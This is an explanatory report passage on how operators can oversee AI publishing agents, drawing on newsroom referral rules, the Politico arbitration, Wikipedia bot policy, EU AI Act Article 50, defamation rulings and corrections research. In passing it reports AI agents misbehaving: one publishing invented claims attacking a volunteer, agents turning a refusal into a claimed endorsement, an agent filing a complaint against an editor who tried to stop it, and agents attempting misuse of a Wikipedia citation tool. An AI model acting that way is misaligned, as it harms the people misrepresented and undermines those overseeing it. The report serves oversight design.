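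Tiers could save a lot of time on the 210 community replies each week. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer 10% of them for a one-minute reading and 2% for a ten-minute check against the sources, and the reviewer also reads a random 5% of the rest. That takes about 72 minutes a week, more than half of it spent checking about four replies against the sources. Reading every reply for one minute would take three and a half hours.

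A reporter who has spent a week on a story wants to see it published, and the editor who assigned it may too. Referral also helps because a senior editor who did not work on the story has less reason to overlook its weaknesses, and will have to defend it if someone complains.

### Referral at the BBC

The BBC's Editorial Guidelines rely heavily on referral. For example, producers have long needed senior approval before recording anyone secretly, because the recording itself is an intrusion that later editing can't undo.

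The BBC applied similar thinking to AI when it revised its guidelines in 2025. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that independent production companies that want to use AI in a programme must discuss it with the BBC during commissioning. A senior editorial figure must be responsible and accountable for that use. The guidelines also require human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI.

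The commissioning rule applies before anyone has made anything, when changing course is easy. The equivalent for a publishing agent is to require approval before it starts a new kind of item, such as restaurant reviews or replies to strangers. This approval, like approval of an agent's plan, doesn't replace reading what the agent then writes.

The guidelines also state that the BBC "must not knowingly and materially mislead audiences through any use of AI". This would be a poor threshold for vetoing an agent's posts, because an operator who never read a false post did not knowingly mislead anyone. Operators could therefore meet the standard more easily by reading less.

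### Turning referral into escalation rules

Newsroom referral rules based on an item's content carry over best to AI agents, because software can check the text of every draft. The table lists suggested rules for four subjects that newsrooms commonly treat as sensitive.

| Subject | Hold the item if it | Before it can go out |
|---|---|---|
| Private people | connects a private person's name with criticism, a dispute or a home address | The reviewer confirms the facts and decides whether readers need the name |
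| Allegations of wrongdoing | states or implies that a person or business broke the law or cheated someone | The reviewer reads the original document, and a senior person or lawyer approves the wording |
| Children | lets readers identify someone under 18, for example from a school and a parent's name | The reviewer removes the identifying details or obtains a parent's consent |
| Health advice | recommends a treatment or a dose, or suggests stopping a medicine | A qualified person approves it, or the agent links to official advice instead |

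A language model that answers one narrow question about each paragraph, such as whether it accuses anyone of anything, will probably enforce these rules better than a list of forbidden words. A list would catch "arrested" and "fraud" but miss a sentence in which a café owner "kept the takings from the charity night". The operator should still read a few of the paragraphs that the model passes.

Each rule will need exceptions on some channels. A local newsletter that covers school football names children every week, so a rule that held every item naming a child would hold every match report and soon exhaust the reviewer's patience. The operator could exempt names the school has published in connection with the match, while still holding any item that reports a child's injury or suspension.

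Health advice differs from the other subjects because the person at risk is a reader, who may never learn that the advice was wrong. Someone who took the wrong dose on a newsletter's advice may blame the medicine, so the operator can't count on a complaint as it usually can when people see themselves falsely accused by name.

Other referral rules depend on journalists knowing when to ask. Newsrooms tell reporters to refer upward if they are in doubt, and experienced reporters can sense when a source is too eager or a story is too neat. An operator can't rely on an agent in the same way. When the AI Village's agents turned Heifer International's refusal into an endorsement, the agent that started the error reported it to the others as good news, so an instruction to ask when unsure would not have helped. Letting an agent flag its own drafts is still worthwhile, since answering a question takes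 only a minute, but the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a draft is safe.

Questions of fairness are also hard to detect, because no phrase in a draft reliably signals them. A reporter might ask a senior editor whether a company has had long enough to respond to criticism, or whether it is decent to quote a grieving father's angry post. Such cases can be found only by random sampling or by reading several items together, usually after publication.

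Rules about how a journalist gathers information, such as the one on secret recording, need a different kind of check, because the finished text may not show what the journalist did. The record of an agent's tool use shows what the agent did, so the software could hold any item if the agent searched for a private person's name while researching it, or found an email address that its owner had not published as a contact. These rules would have applied to some of the worst cases described earlier, including MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh and the AI Village's email to Rob Pike.

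Referral also needs someone available to decide. The agent MJ Rathbun referred some comments to its operator, who usually told it to answer them itself. A newsroom has a deputy on duty when the editor is asleep, but a hobbyist usually doesn't. The software should therefore leave an item unpublished until someone approves it. An operator working alone can also cut the sensitive passage, reread it after a day, or ask a friend who knows the subject. Cutting is usually best for a newsletter, because the other stories can still go out on time.

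### What news organisations require of AI text

The Associated Press has one of the strictest policies among the large news organisations. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), its journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription, headlines and story summaries, among other tasks. AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review all AI output. In a similar earlier version, AP described experiments with Spanish translations, summaries and suggested headlines, and said a staff member edited each "as necessary" before publication.

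The Washington Times gives AI a much larger role, letting it draft whole articles, provided that the editorial team fact-checks, edits and approves each one before publication and labels it as AI-assisted. Both organisations require a person to approve each story, though they differ on whether AI may write it.

The clearest exception is in *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the journalism institute Poynter. It allows a newsroom to publish some AI output, such as a chatbot's answers, without prior human review. The newsroom promises that these tools have clear safeguards, are "trained on verified material" and are regularly monitored by the editorial team. The exception is practical, since a reader who asks a chatbot a question won't wait for an editor to review the answer.

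That reason doesn't apply to most publishing agents. A weekly newsletter doesn't have to go out at an exact second, and a wrong sentence in it reaches every subscriber, while a chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one person. The exception suits the social account and the community replies better because they lose value when they are late. But an agent that reads the open web doesn't meet the condition about verified material unless its operator restricts it to approved sources.

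AP made a different kind of exception in 2014, when it stopped checking most of its templated earnings stories after recording their errors for several months. A record of errors in the stories concerned is a sounder basis for publishing without review than a general promise of safeguards. An operator could do the same for one type of item at a time, such as concert listings, and keep reviewing the rest.

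Not every newsroom has a policy like AP's. A working group at CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, reviewed 30 research articles and concluded that many newsrooms use AI without formal rules. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (2026) compares public documents from Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian. It finds no single pattern and links the differences partly to how each organisation is funded. Publishers may also resist enforceable commitments. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in contract talks at The New York Times, management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one that would have required human oversight of any use of AI.

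A promise of human review is also weak evidence that anyone reads carefully. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* describes an article of 15 April 2026 by The New York Times' Canada bureau chief. An AI tool had summarised the views of the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, and presented the summary as a quotation. The newspaper published the invented quotation and corrected it only weeks later, adding that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. Searching for the exact words would have taken about a minute. "A person must find every quotation in its original source" is a more useful rule than "a person must review every item", because the operator can tell whether the reviewer has followed it.

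Some editors now doubt that a final human check is enough. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 senior editors, technology leaders and academics. According to Media Helping Media's summary of her findings, *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*, most newsrooms still oversee AI through basic guidelines and a commitment to involve a person, and many interviewees no longer think this controls the risks. Their doubts are consistent with the experiments on reviewers, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. However, these are the views of people who manage AI projects, and interviews can't show how many errors their newsrooms miss.

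### The arbitration at Politico

A dispute arose at the political news site Politico after it launched products that bypassed its rules for reviewing AI text. Journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News had ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would substantially change journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

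In August 2024, Politico began showing AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention near the top of its homepage. Staff had about an hour's warning, according to Landymore, in *Politico's Owner Is Embarrassing Its Journalists With Garbled AI Slop*. The summaries included invented quotations, misspelt names, and terms that Politico's style guide barred, such as "criminal migrants". Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate.

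In March 2025, Politico launched Report-Builder, which wrote policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers and cited the journalists' own articles. Roush (2025), in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*, lists errors the union alleged, including a claim that Roe v. Wade was still law and invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist. When the union's chair asked for a report on President Biden's oil policies, every policy in it was President Trump's.

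The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had broken the contract by launching both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Politico had published the summaries outside its normal content system and without human editing, and had not corrected their errors. He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work for accuracy and reliability. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but had to "adapt quickly", according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025). In May 2026, NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that neither product would be available again.

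Most of these details come from the union, which was trying to win the case. The arbitrator was interpreting one contract, so his ruling places no duty on publishers without such a clause, or on hobbyists. The evidence is much stronger on how the errors reached readers than on how often AI makes them, because neither the ruling nor the union's announcements give an error rate, and the tools used models from 2024 and 2025.

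Politico already had editors, a style guide and a corrections procedure, but the summaries bypassed all three because they reached the homepage by a separate route. An operator can make the same mistake by giving an agent a second way to publish, such as a direct connection to a social account that skips the newsletter's review queue. Every route to the public should pass through the same program. Such a program could also have caught "criminal migrants" by searching drafts for terms in the style guide, without taking any reviewer time.

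Report-Builder is also a test of Poynter's exception. Like a chatbot, it wrote on demand, so an editor could not have read each report without making the subscriber wait. It drew on Politico's own reporting, which is about as well verified as any source material. It still produced reports that the arbitrator called "erroneous and even absurd", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, so good sources evidently do not make unreviewed text safe. Poynter's other condition, regular monitoring, might have helped, because anyone who requested a few reports on familiar subjects would have seen errors as obvious as the one about Biden.

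### The summer reading list of 2025

Serious errors can appear in pieces that seem too minor to edit, as well as in obviously important ones such as political summaries on a homepage. In May 2025, two large American newspapers published a list of novels for the beach in which most of the books did not exist.

The list appeared in "Heat Index", a summer supplement that came with the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. It recommended *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, who are real novelists but never wrote those books. Ten of the 15 titles were invented, according to Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes 'Summer Reading List' of Fake Books Created With AI*. The supplement's author, Marco Buscaglia, used AI for research and didn't check the results. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*,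 he said he couldn't believe he had missed something "so obvious".

The newspapers had bought the supplement containing the list from King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Buscaglia told NPR, for *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, that the Sun-Times trusted the content it bought to be accurate and that he had betrayed that trust. The writer, the distributor and the two newspapers could each have looked up a title before readers saw the list, but each buyer could easily have assumed that the seller had checked.

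Almost any fact-check would have found an invented title. A reviewer who looked up one title at random would have had a two-in-three chance of picking an invented one. The chance of finding at least one rose to 90% with two titles and 98% with three, and looking them up in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes. Reading the list without looking anything up would have worked less well, because an invented novel by a real novelist looks no different from a real one that the editor hasn't heard of.

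Finding one invented book should also have led the reviewer to check everything else by the same writer, much as one bad item ends the sampling stage in Dodge's plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that an article on hammocks in the same supplement cited journal references that appeared fictitious or that nobody could verify.

It was reasonable to judge the list low-stakes for readers, who might waste ten minutes looking for a book. The newspapers suffered far more. The supplement came out on a Sunday, and by Tuesday morning the list had spread widely on the social network Bluesky. Fortune (2025) reports that King Features fired Buscaglia. An operator estimating the harm of a bad item should therefore include harm to the publication's reputation, which depends on how foolish the error looks as well as how much it hurts anyone. A newsletter that recommends an invented café may lose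 more subscribers than one that gives outdated opening hours for a real café.

The case also shows that vetting sources in advance, a common safeguard for automated newsletters, can fail. The Sun-Times and the Inquirer are established newspapers that any operator would approve. An agent that summarised the supplement accurately would have repeated ten invented books, and a second model comparing the summary with the source would have found no error. When an item recommends a book or a shop, the software should also confirm that it exists, using a library catalogue for the book or an official website for the shop.

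### Columnists, letters pages and who answers for the text

Newspapers edit some material much less strictly. An editor may think a columnist's argument is foolish and print it anyway, with a note that the views are the author's own. Letters pages work similarly, though the newspaper barely knows many of the writers. Readers expect opinions there and give them less weight, and a columnist whose editor cut every doubtful judgement would not be worth reading. Anthropic similarly sets a high bar for vetoing Claude Opus 3's essays and states that the model does not speak for the company.

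Critics reply that a columnist, unlike an AI model, is a person who answers for what they write. The American journalists' union NewsGuild, whose demands Ponsford quotes, argues that machines "don't care about the facts" and that journalists must have the final say in published work. Barrett wrote in AP's first rules on generative AI, *Standards around generative AI* (2023), that AP's journalists are accountable for the accuracy and fairness of what AP publishes. Ole Reissmann, who directs AI at the German magazine Der Spiegel, described a similar worry to the Reuters Institute, that AI companies' systems now take news articles apart, reassemble them in ways the magazine doesn't control, and attach its name to the result.

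Journalists treat a byline as a promise of this kind, and some withhold their names when they can't keep it. NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* describes staff who did this over an AI tool from USA Today Co. The New York Times' union wants reporters to have the right to remove their names from any piece in which the newspaper used AI without their knowledge.

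A Politico editor drew almost the opposite conclusion from the lack of an author. According to Techdirt, a fierce critic of the company, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that AI can't and shouldn't be held to journalists' ethical standards because programmers created it. This would mean that text needs less checking when no journalist wrote it. Readers of Politico's homepage had no reason to apply a lower standard, since the summaries appeared under the same name as everything else.

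The cases only partly support the critics. Having an accountable human author did not prevent the invented books or the invented Poilievre quotation, and The New York Times also had editors. But it did affect what happened afterward. Buscaglia explained within days how the error had happened and said it was his fault "100 percent", and The New York Times published a correction that described the reporter's mistake. At Politico, where the summaries had no author, the errors disappeared from the page without a written correction. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, and Shambaugh never found out for certain who had chosen to attack him.

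An operator can supply most of what is missing by naming a person who is responsible for the agent. Readers must be able to reach that person, who must be able to delete a post, pause the agent and publish a correction. Otherwise the name is only there for show, like the testimonials in Good Daily's newsletters. An operator who signs the agent's work also has more reason to read it.

The comparison with columnists is weakest on trust. An editor hires a columnist after reading years of their work, and a columnist who invents a quotation may never find another job. An agent has no career to lose, and a change of model or persona file can make its past record irrelevant. Letters pages are a closer match in this respect, because the editor often knows nothing about the writer. But letters editors choose a few letters from many and commonly confirm that the writer is real, so letters get more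 screening than most agents' posts do.

Newspapers let columnists express opinions, but not make false statements of fact about people. MJ Rathbun's post was written like an opinion column. A careful opinion editor would have allowed the claim that matplotlib's policy was unfair, but would have stopped the post because it presented invented details about a volunteer as fact.

It therefore makes sense to decide sentence by sentence what to review lightly. In an essay about what retirement means to a language model, nearly every sentence is opinion or reflection, and an editor has little to veto. But a sentence in the same essay claiming that a named researcher falsified data needs the checks a news story would get. A local newsletter consists almost entirely of dates, places, names and prices, so its operator gains very little from a columnist's freedom.

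## Rules set by platforms, communities and law

A newsroom's rules bind only its own staff, but an operator whose agent posts on someone else's website also has to follow that site's rules, and often legal requirements too. Wikipedia has some of the most detailed rules, because its volunteers have been approving automated accounts since the 2000s.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits without further human decisions once someone has launched it. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy held bots to a high standard because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and they can cause severe disruption if they malfunction.

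1. **Task.** The operator sets up a separate account whose name shows that it is a bot. They state what it will do, whether it runs by itself, how often and how fast.
2. **Request.** The operator applies on a public page and shows that other editors want the task done. Anyone active there can comment.
3. **Trial.** A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, authorises a short trial, commonly of about 50 edits or a week or two.
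4. **Inspection.** The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors give feedback. The group can extend the trial if problems appear.
5. **Approval.** The group approves that task only. Small fixes to the program are fine, but a new task usually needs a new request.
6. **Operation.** The bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can press.
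7. **Withdrawal.** Editors can ask for a re-examination, which may end in new conditions or loss of approval. An administrator can block a malfunctioning bot without waiting for this.

Fifty clean edits are weak evidence because, by the earlier formula, they are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, or about 70 bad edits an hour at 20 edits a minute. Wikipedia can tolerate this risk because anyone can reverse an edit, and because a conventional bot does much the same thing every time, so its first 50 edits are a good guide to the next 50,000. A language model's output varies more, so a trial of the same size would be less informative about a publishing agent.

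The policy deals with this difficulty by restricting what a bot can do alone. Unsupervised bots should not make changes that would normally need human attention, such as correcting spelling and grammar. The policy allows exceptions if the operator can show that no wrong changes will result, or if the community has accepted a known rate of them, as it has for bots that remove vandalism. Writing a paragraph takes more judgement than correcting grammar, so the restriction should apply to it too.

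Operators elsewhere could borrow two other parts of the policy. Bots with administrator powers can do more damage, so their operators must monitor them closely during trials and after every code update, and shut them down at the first sign of a fault. The operator, rather than the bot's account, should also answer any messages about the bot. TomWikiAssist, the agent that filed a complaint against an editor who tried to stop it, would have broken this rule even if it had been an approved bot.

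### Language models and agents on Wikipedia

Since March 2026, Wikipedia has also restricted the text itself, with what its page on large language models calls a "near-blanket ban". Its editors had previously banned only new articles that a model wrote from scratch. The new guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after human review, and they may use a model to translate articles from other languages.

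*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the guideline and that support was overwhelming. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, said it addressed problems with both people and AI agents. Editors can apply it even when they can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a passage.

The older bot rules are harder to apply to agents. The Wikipedian describes a debate in which some editors argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covers agents. Others replied that it was designed to catch fast, high-volume editing, while an agent can edit as slowly as a person. TomWikiAssist edited at that pace. Speed limits give reviewers time to keep up but don't help anyone recognise an agent.

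In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attempted to edit Wikipedia pages (Greig, 2026). It reported that some of the edits were potentially malicious and meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had disclosed the agents to the Wikipedia community or asked it to approve them. The edits did not reach readers, but the case shows that an approval process restrains only operators who apply for approval.

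Strict bans may discourage disclosure. TomWikiAssist was blocked after admitting it was an agent, while an undisclosed agent may go on editing. An approval process gives honest operators a reason to disclose their agents. Wikipedia's current rules still let them apply to run narrow tasks such as repairing dead links, but not to write articles.

### Social networks and newsletter hosts

The rules of commercial platforms are mostly about labels and unwanted contact. They change often, so an operator should read the current version before launching an agent and again every few months. The main points, as they stood in 2025, were these:

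| Platform | Label and responsible person | Unsolicited replies |
|---|---|---|
| X | A bot must make clear what it is and who is responsible for it | Allowed only if the person has asked for contact or clearly signalled a wish for it; AI reply bots need X's written approval |
| Bluesky | Operators can label an account as a bot | Bots should interact only with people who have tagged them |
| Mastodon | A setting marks an account as automated | Each server's administrators decide |
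| Reddit | Varies by community | Moderators of each community decide, within site-wide rules against spam |
| Substack | No general duty to label AI-written text | Rules against spam apply |

Some platforms' limits on replies would rule out the hypothetical stream of community replies. On Bluesky or X, most of the people the agent answers would not have tagged it or asked to hear from it, so even a helpful and accurate answer could break the rules. The newsletter has the fewest problems because its readers subscribed. Substack already hosts Claude's Corner and the AI Village agents' blogs, so it evidently accepts newsletters that are open about their AI authors.

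Enforcement can be slow even when a community has a clear rule. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments over about four months, despite a community rule against undisclosed AI text. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them, and Reddit then banned the accounts. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it. This may have kept out harmful comments, but members still did not know they were arguing with an AI.

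Some communities prefer to restrict what an agent is able to do. According to *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), participants at a meeting of Libera.Chat, a chat network used mainly by free-software projects, reaffirmed that the network should ban agent software that can even theoretically "wander", because such agents had caused trouble for their administrators. They put off wider policy changes on language models and planned to return to them in January 2027. An operator can easily comply with a ban on wandering by confining the agent to one channel, but cannot comply while giving it a browser and instructions to socialise.

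### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that deals directly with AI-written text. Most of its demanding rules, including those on human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in courts or school admissions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that systems change little after release and that each party's role is clear. An agent that rewrites its own persona file violates the first assumption.

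Article 50 avoids part of this problem because one of its duties applies to published text, whatever kind of system wrote it. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty falls on the operator of a publishing agent, and it can apply to operators outside the EU because the Act covers systems whose output people use there. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, which may protect some hobbyists, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers a newsletter with thousands of readers.

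The operator doesn't have to disclose anything if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both are required, so naming an editor who never reads the newsletter isn't enough.

The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that summer postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but left this duty in place. They also gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a newsletter business with a turnover of €20,000 would face a fine of at most €600.

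Two documents explain how to comply. One is a code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary. It includes an optional icon for publishers to use as a label. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board accept the code as a way of showing compliance. The other is a set of guidelines dated 20 July 2026, which the European Commission (2026) said it would formally adopt once all the translations were ready. The guidelines help national authorities apply the Act, but courts have the last word on what it means.

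The guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, lists politics, public administration, justice, public health and consumer safety, along with cultural, financial or scientific developments that are open to public debate. A local newsletter's summary of a council budget clearly counts, while a list of concerts probably doesn't, though most newsletters contain more than that.

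The exemption for reviewed text is narrower. Stephenson Harwood reports that the review must be substantive, not cursory, and that any material change by an AI after a person has signed off cancels the exemption. In an example from DLA Piper (2026), a financial firm that publishes AI-written market commentary without substantive human review would have to disclose that AI wrote it. Many automated newsletters could lose the exemption by accident, for example if a model shortens the stories or rewrites a headline after the editor approves them. The publishing software should make human approval the last step and block any text that differs from the approved version.

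### Would reading a tenth of the posts count?

An operator who reads a random tenth of the social account's posts might argue that this is "editorial control", which the Act allows as an alternative to review. A newspaper's editor-in-chief doesn't read every story either. An operator who also vets the sources, bans risky subjects and can stop the agent has at least as much influence over the content as some editors.

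The argument probably fails. A newspaper's editor-in-chief relies on other people who have read each story, whereas nobody has read the other nine tenths of the agent's posts. The exemption also applies to each text separately, so carefully checking Monday's post does not exempt Tuesday's. The argument is even weaker if the operator samples posts after publication, because the code's signatories commit to policies for review or editorial control "prior to publication", according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The tenth that the operator reads properly before publication could qualify, but labelling only the other posts would be confusing.

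Labelling everything takes much less time than qualifying for the exemption. Checking 35 posts a week against their sources at ten minutes each would take almost six hours, while a label takes a few minutes to set up. The operator can use the saved time to read the riskiest posts. Labelling is also more honest when review is light, because readers who see no label may assume a person has vouched for every sentence.

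Replies to individuals may need an AI notice even if a person has reviewed them. Another part of Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement has no exemption for reviewed text. An operator who builds an agent and runs it under their own name may count as its provider, so the safest course is to put the notice in the agent's profile and in its first message to each person.

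### Who answers for a defamatory post

Labeling a post as AI-generated doesn't make a false accusation in it lawful. An AI agent is not a legal person, so anyone it defames has to sue the operator, the company that made the model or the platform. United States law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That protection doesn't cover anyone who created or helped create the content, which probably includes an operator who set up an agent to write it.

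Few decided cases concern an agent that published on its own account. The closest is a German case in which Grok posted on X the false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, treating the claim as the company's own statement. xAI had made the model and also ran the account, so the ruling doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when a hobbyist runs somebody else's model.

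An earlier German ruling is more relevant to ordinary operators. A business information website used software to process official notices and wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. In February 2024, the Kiel Regional Court held the website's operator liable even though no person had been involved in the error. The mistake resembles Patch's stories from the wrong Springfield, but this one damaged a firm's credit.

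In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, but an operator who blamed their agent for a libel would be making much the same argument.

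American companies have had more success. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had suffered no loss. A publishing agent's operator could use few of these defences, because readers are expected to believe a newsletter and a false claim in it goes to all of them. In August 2025, Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its chatbot's false statements, but a settlement sets no precedent.

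The central question in a negligence case would be how much care the operator should have taken, and these rulings give little guidance on that. A claimant could argue that publishing accusations nobody has read is careless in itself. The operator could reply that they had banned crime stories, held every item that named a private person and read a random sample of the rest. These precautions clearly strengthen the operator's case, but nobody can say whether they would be enough.

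The operator's legal position becomes much worse after a complaint. If the agent has saved the false claim in its memory file and repeats it a week later, the repeat is a new publication by an operator who has been told the claim is false. An operator who removes a defamatory post therefore also needs to remove the claim from the agent's memory.

An injured person can sue an agent's operator only if they can find out who it is. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous, so the volunteer the agent attacked had nobody obvious to sue. Rules like X's, which require a bot to show who is responsible for it, would help such victims more than another court ruling, if the platform enforced them.

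### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers and companies have also tried to agree on good practice. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, the last being human oversight.

The principle recommends human decisions at defined points, because people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. The choice of points depends on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The principle lists approval in advance, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review as methods that operators can combine. Operators can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

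This supports a plan such as reading every post at first and later reading a weekly batch. However, Bengio and colleagues do not say how many clean items would justify the change, and the principle describes how to relax checks but not when to restore them. Dodge's 1943 plan covers both points more fully. The principle improves on Dodge by considering harm as well as error rates, so a clean record on concert listings would not justify letting an agent publish accusations.

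Another principle in the companion report is that people must always be able to stop an agent, and that the agent must not be able to interfere. The operator should also be able to reverse what the agent has done. A publishing agent's off switch should therefore be in the posting program, where the agent can't edit it, along with a command that hides everything posted since a chosen time. The report cites IBM's "containment ladder", which ranges from slowing an agent down to shutting it off permanently. A social account could drop to one post a day while its operator investigates a minor fault.

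The consensus has no legal force, and its evidence is mostly company documents and policy frameworks. It shows that experts from competing companies and governments could agree on graduated oversight, but it doesn't measure whether agents under such oversight do less harm.

### What the rules leave to the operator

The table compares what the different rules require for each of the four choices. "Open" means that the operator has to decide.

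| Rules | Review cadence | Veto threshold | Escalation rule | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bot policy | Every trial edit; afterwards mostly open | No unsupervised changes that need judgement | Stop button, then the operator, then administrators | Public edit history and requests, but no account of causes |
| X and Bluesky | Open | No unsolicited automated replies, with few exceptions | Open | Open |
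| Article 50 | Every item before publication, or a label | Open | Open, though someone must be responsible if there is no label | Open |
| Defamation law | Open | No false, damaging claims published without due care | Open | Open |
| Singapore Consensus | By risk, relaxed as reliability is shown | Open | Human decisions at defined points | Logs that allow people to reconstruct what the agent did |

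The rules are most specific about what an outsider can check, such as whether an account is labeled or has replied to someone who had not tagged it. They are vaguest about how doubtful a claim must be before a reviewer stops it, because that depends on what the reviewer knew. A labeled newsletter full of wrong dates and prices could still comply with all the rules if it defamed nobody.

Incident records get the least attention in these rules. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but only from providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models. An operator whose newsletter wrongly accused a café owner of theft might have to pay damages, but none of these rules would require them to record how the accusation got past their checks.

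## Corrections and incident records

Corrections are public and easy to count, but they understate how often a publication makes mistakes because they include only errors that somebody noticed and the publisher chose to admit. Researchers have measured how much corrections leave out by asking people who appear in newspaper stories whether the stories were right.

### How few errors newspapers correct

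Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, studied errors in 3,600 locally written stories from ten American daily newspapers. For each story, researchers asked one person with first-hand knowledge of the events to check the facts. Slate reports that about 69% replied and that these respondents found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those they checked. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220 stories, or 1.9%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

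In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one in ten sources told the newspaper about the errors they had found. Many thought the errors were too trivial, and some expected no result or feared retaliation. The newspapers corrected only four of the 130 stories that drew a complaint. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

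People who appear in a story can misjudge its accuracy. Misquotation was one of their most common complaints, and someone who regrets a remark may sincerely remember saying something else. Many of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong job title. But *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29. Mistaken complaints from sources therefore probably don't explain most of the high error rates.

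Porlezza and colleagues repeated Maier's survey in Europe. Sources found factual errors in 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of 154 Italian ones, although the Italian figure is weak because only 15% of the people contacted there replied. Newspapers in the two countries had no corrections columns at the time, so the absence of published corrections did not show that their stories were accurate.

A corrections page is an unreliable record of errors when the operator corrects few of them. If an operator corrected only 2% of bad posts, a social account with 18 bad posts a year would have about a 70% chance of an empty page at the end of the year. With 90 bad posts, the chance would still be 16%. Readers also don't know what share of errors the operator corrects, and an operator who never looks for errors will always have an empty page.

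A long list of corrections may be a good sign. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the increase to the newspaper inviting complaints by email and on a free telephone line. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

An empty corrections page is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy unless the publisher also states how many items someone checked. If a reviewer has checked 150 random posts and found no errors, the earlier bound for a clean run puts the defect rate below about 2%. That bound is somewhat higher if the reviewer misses some errors.

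### Errors that disappear without a notice

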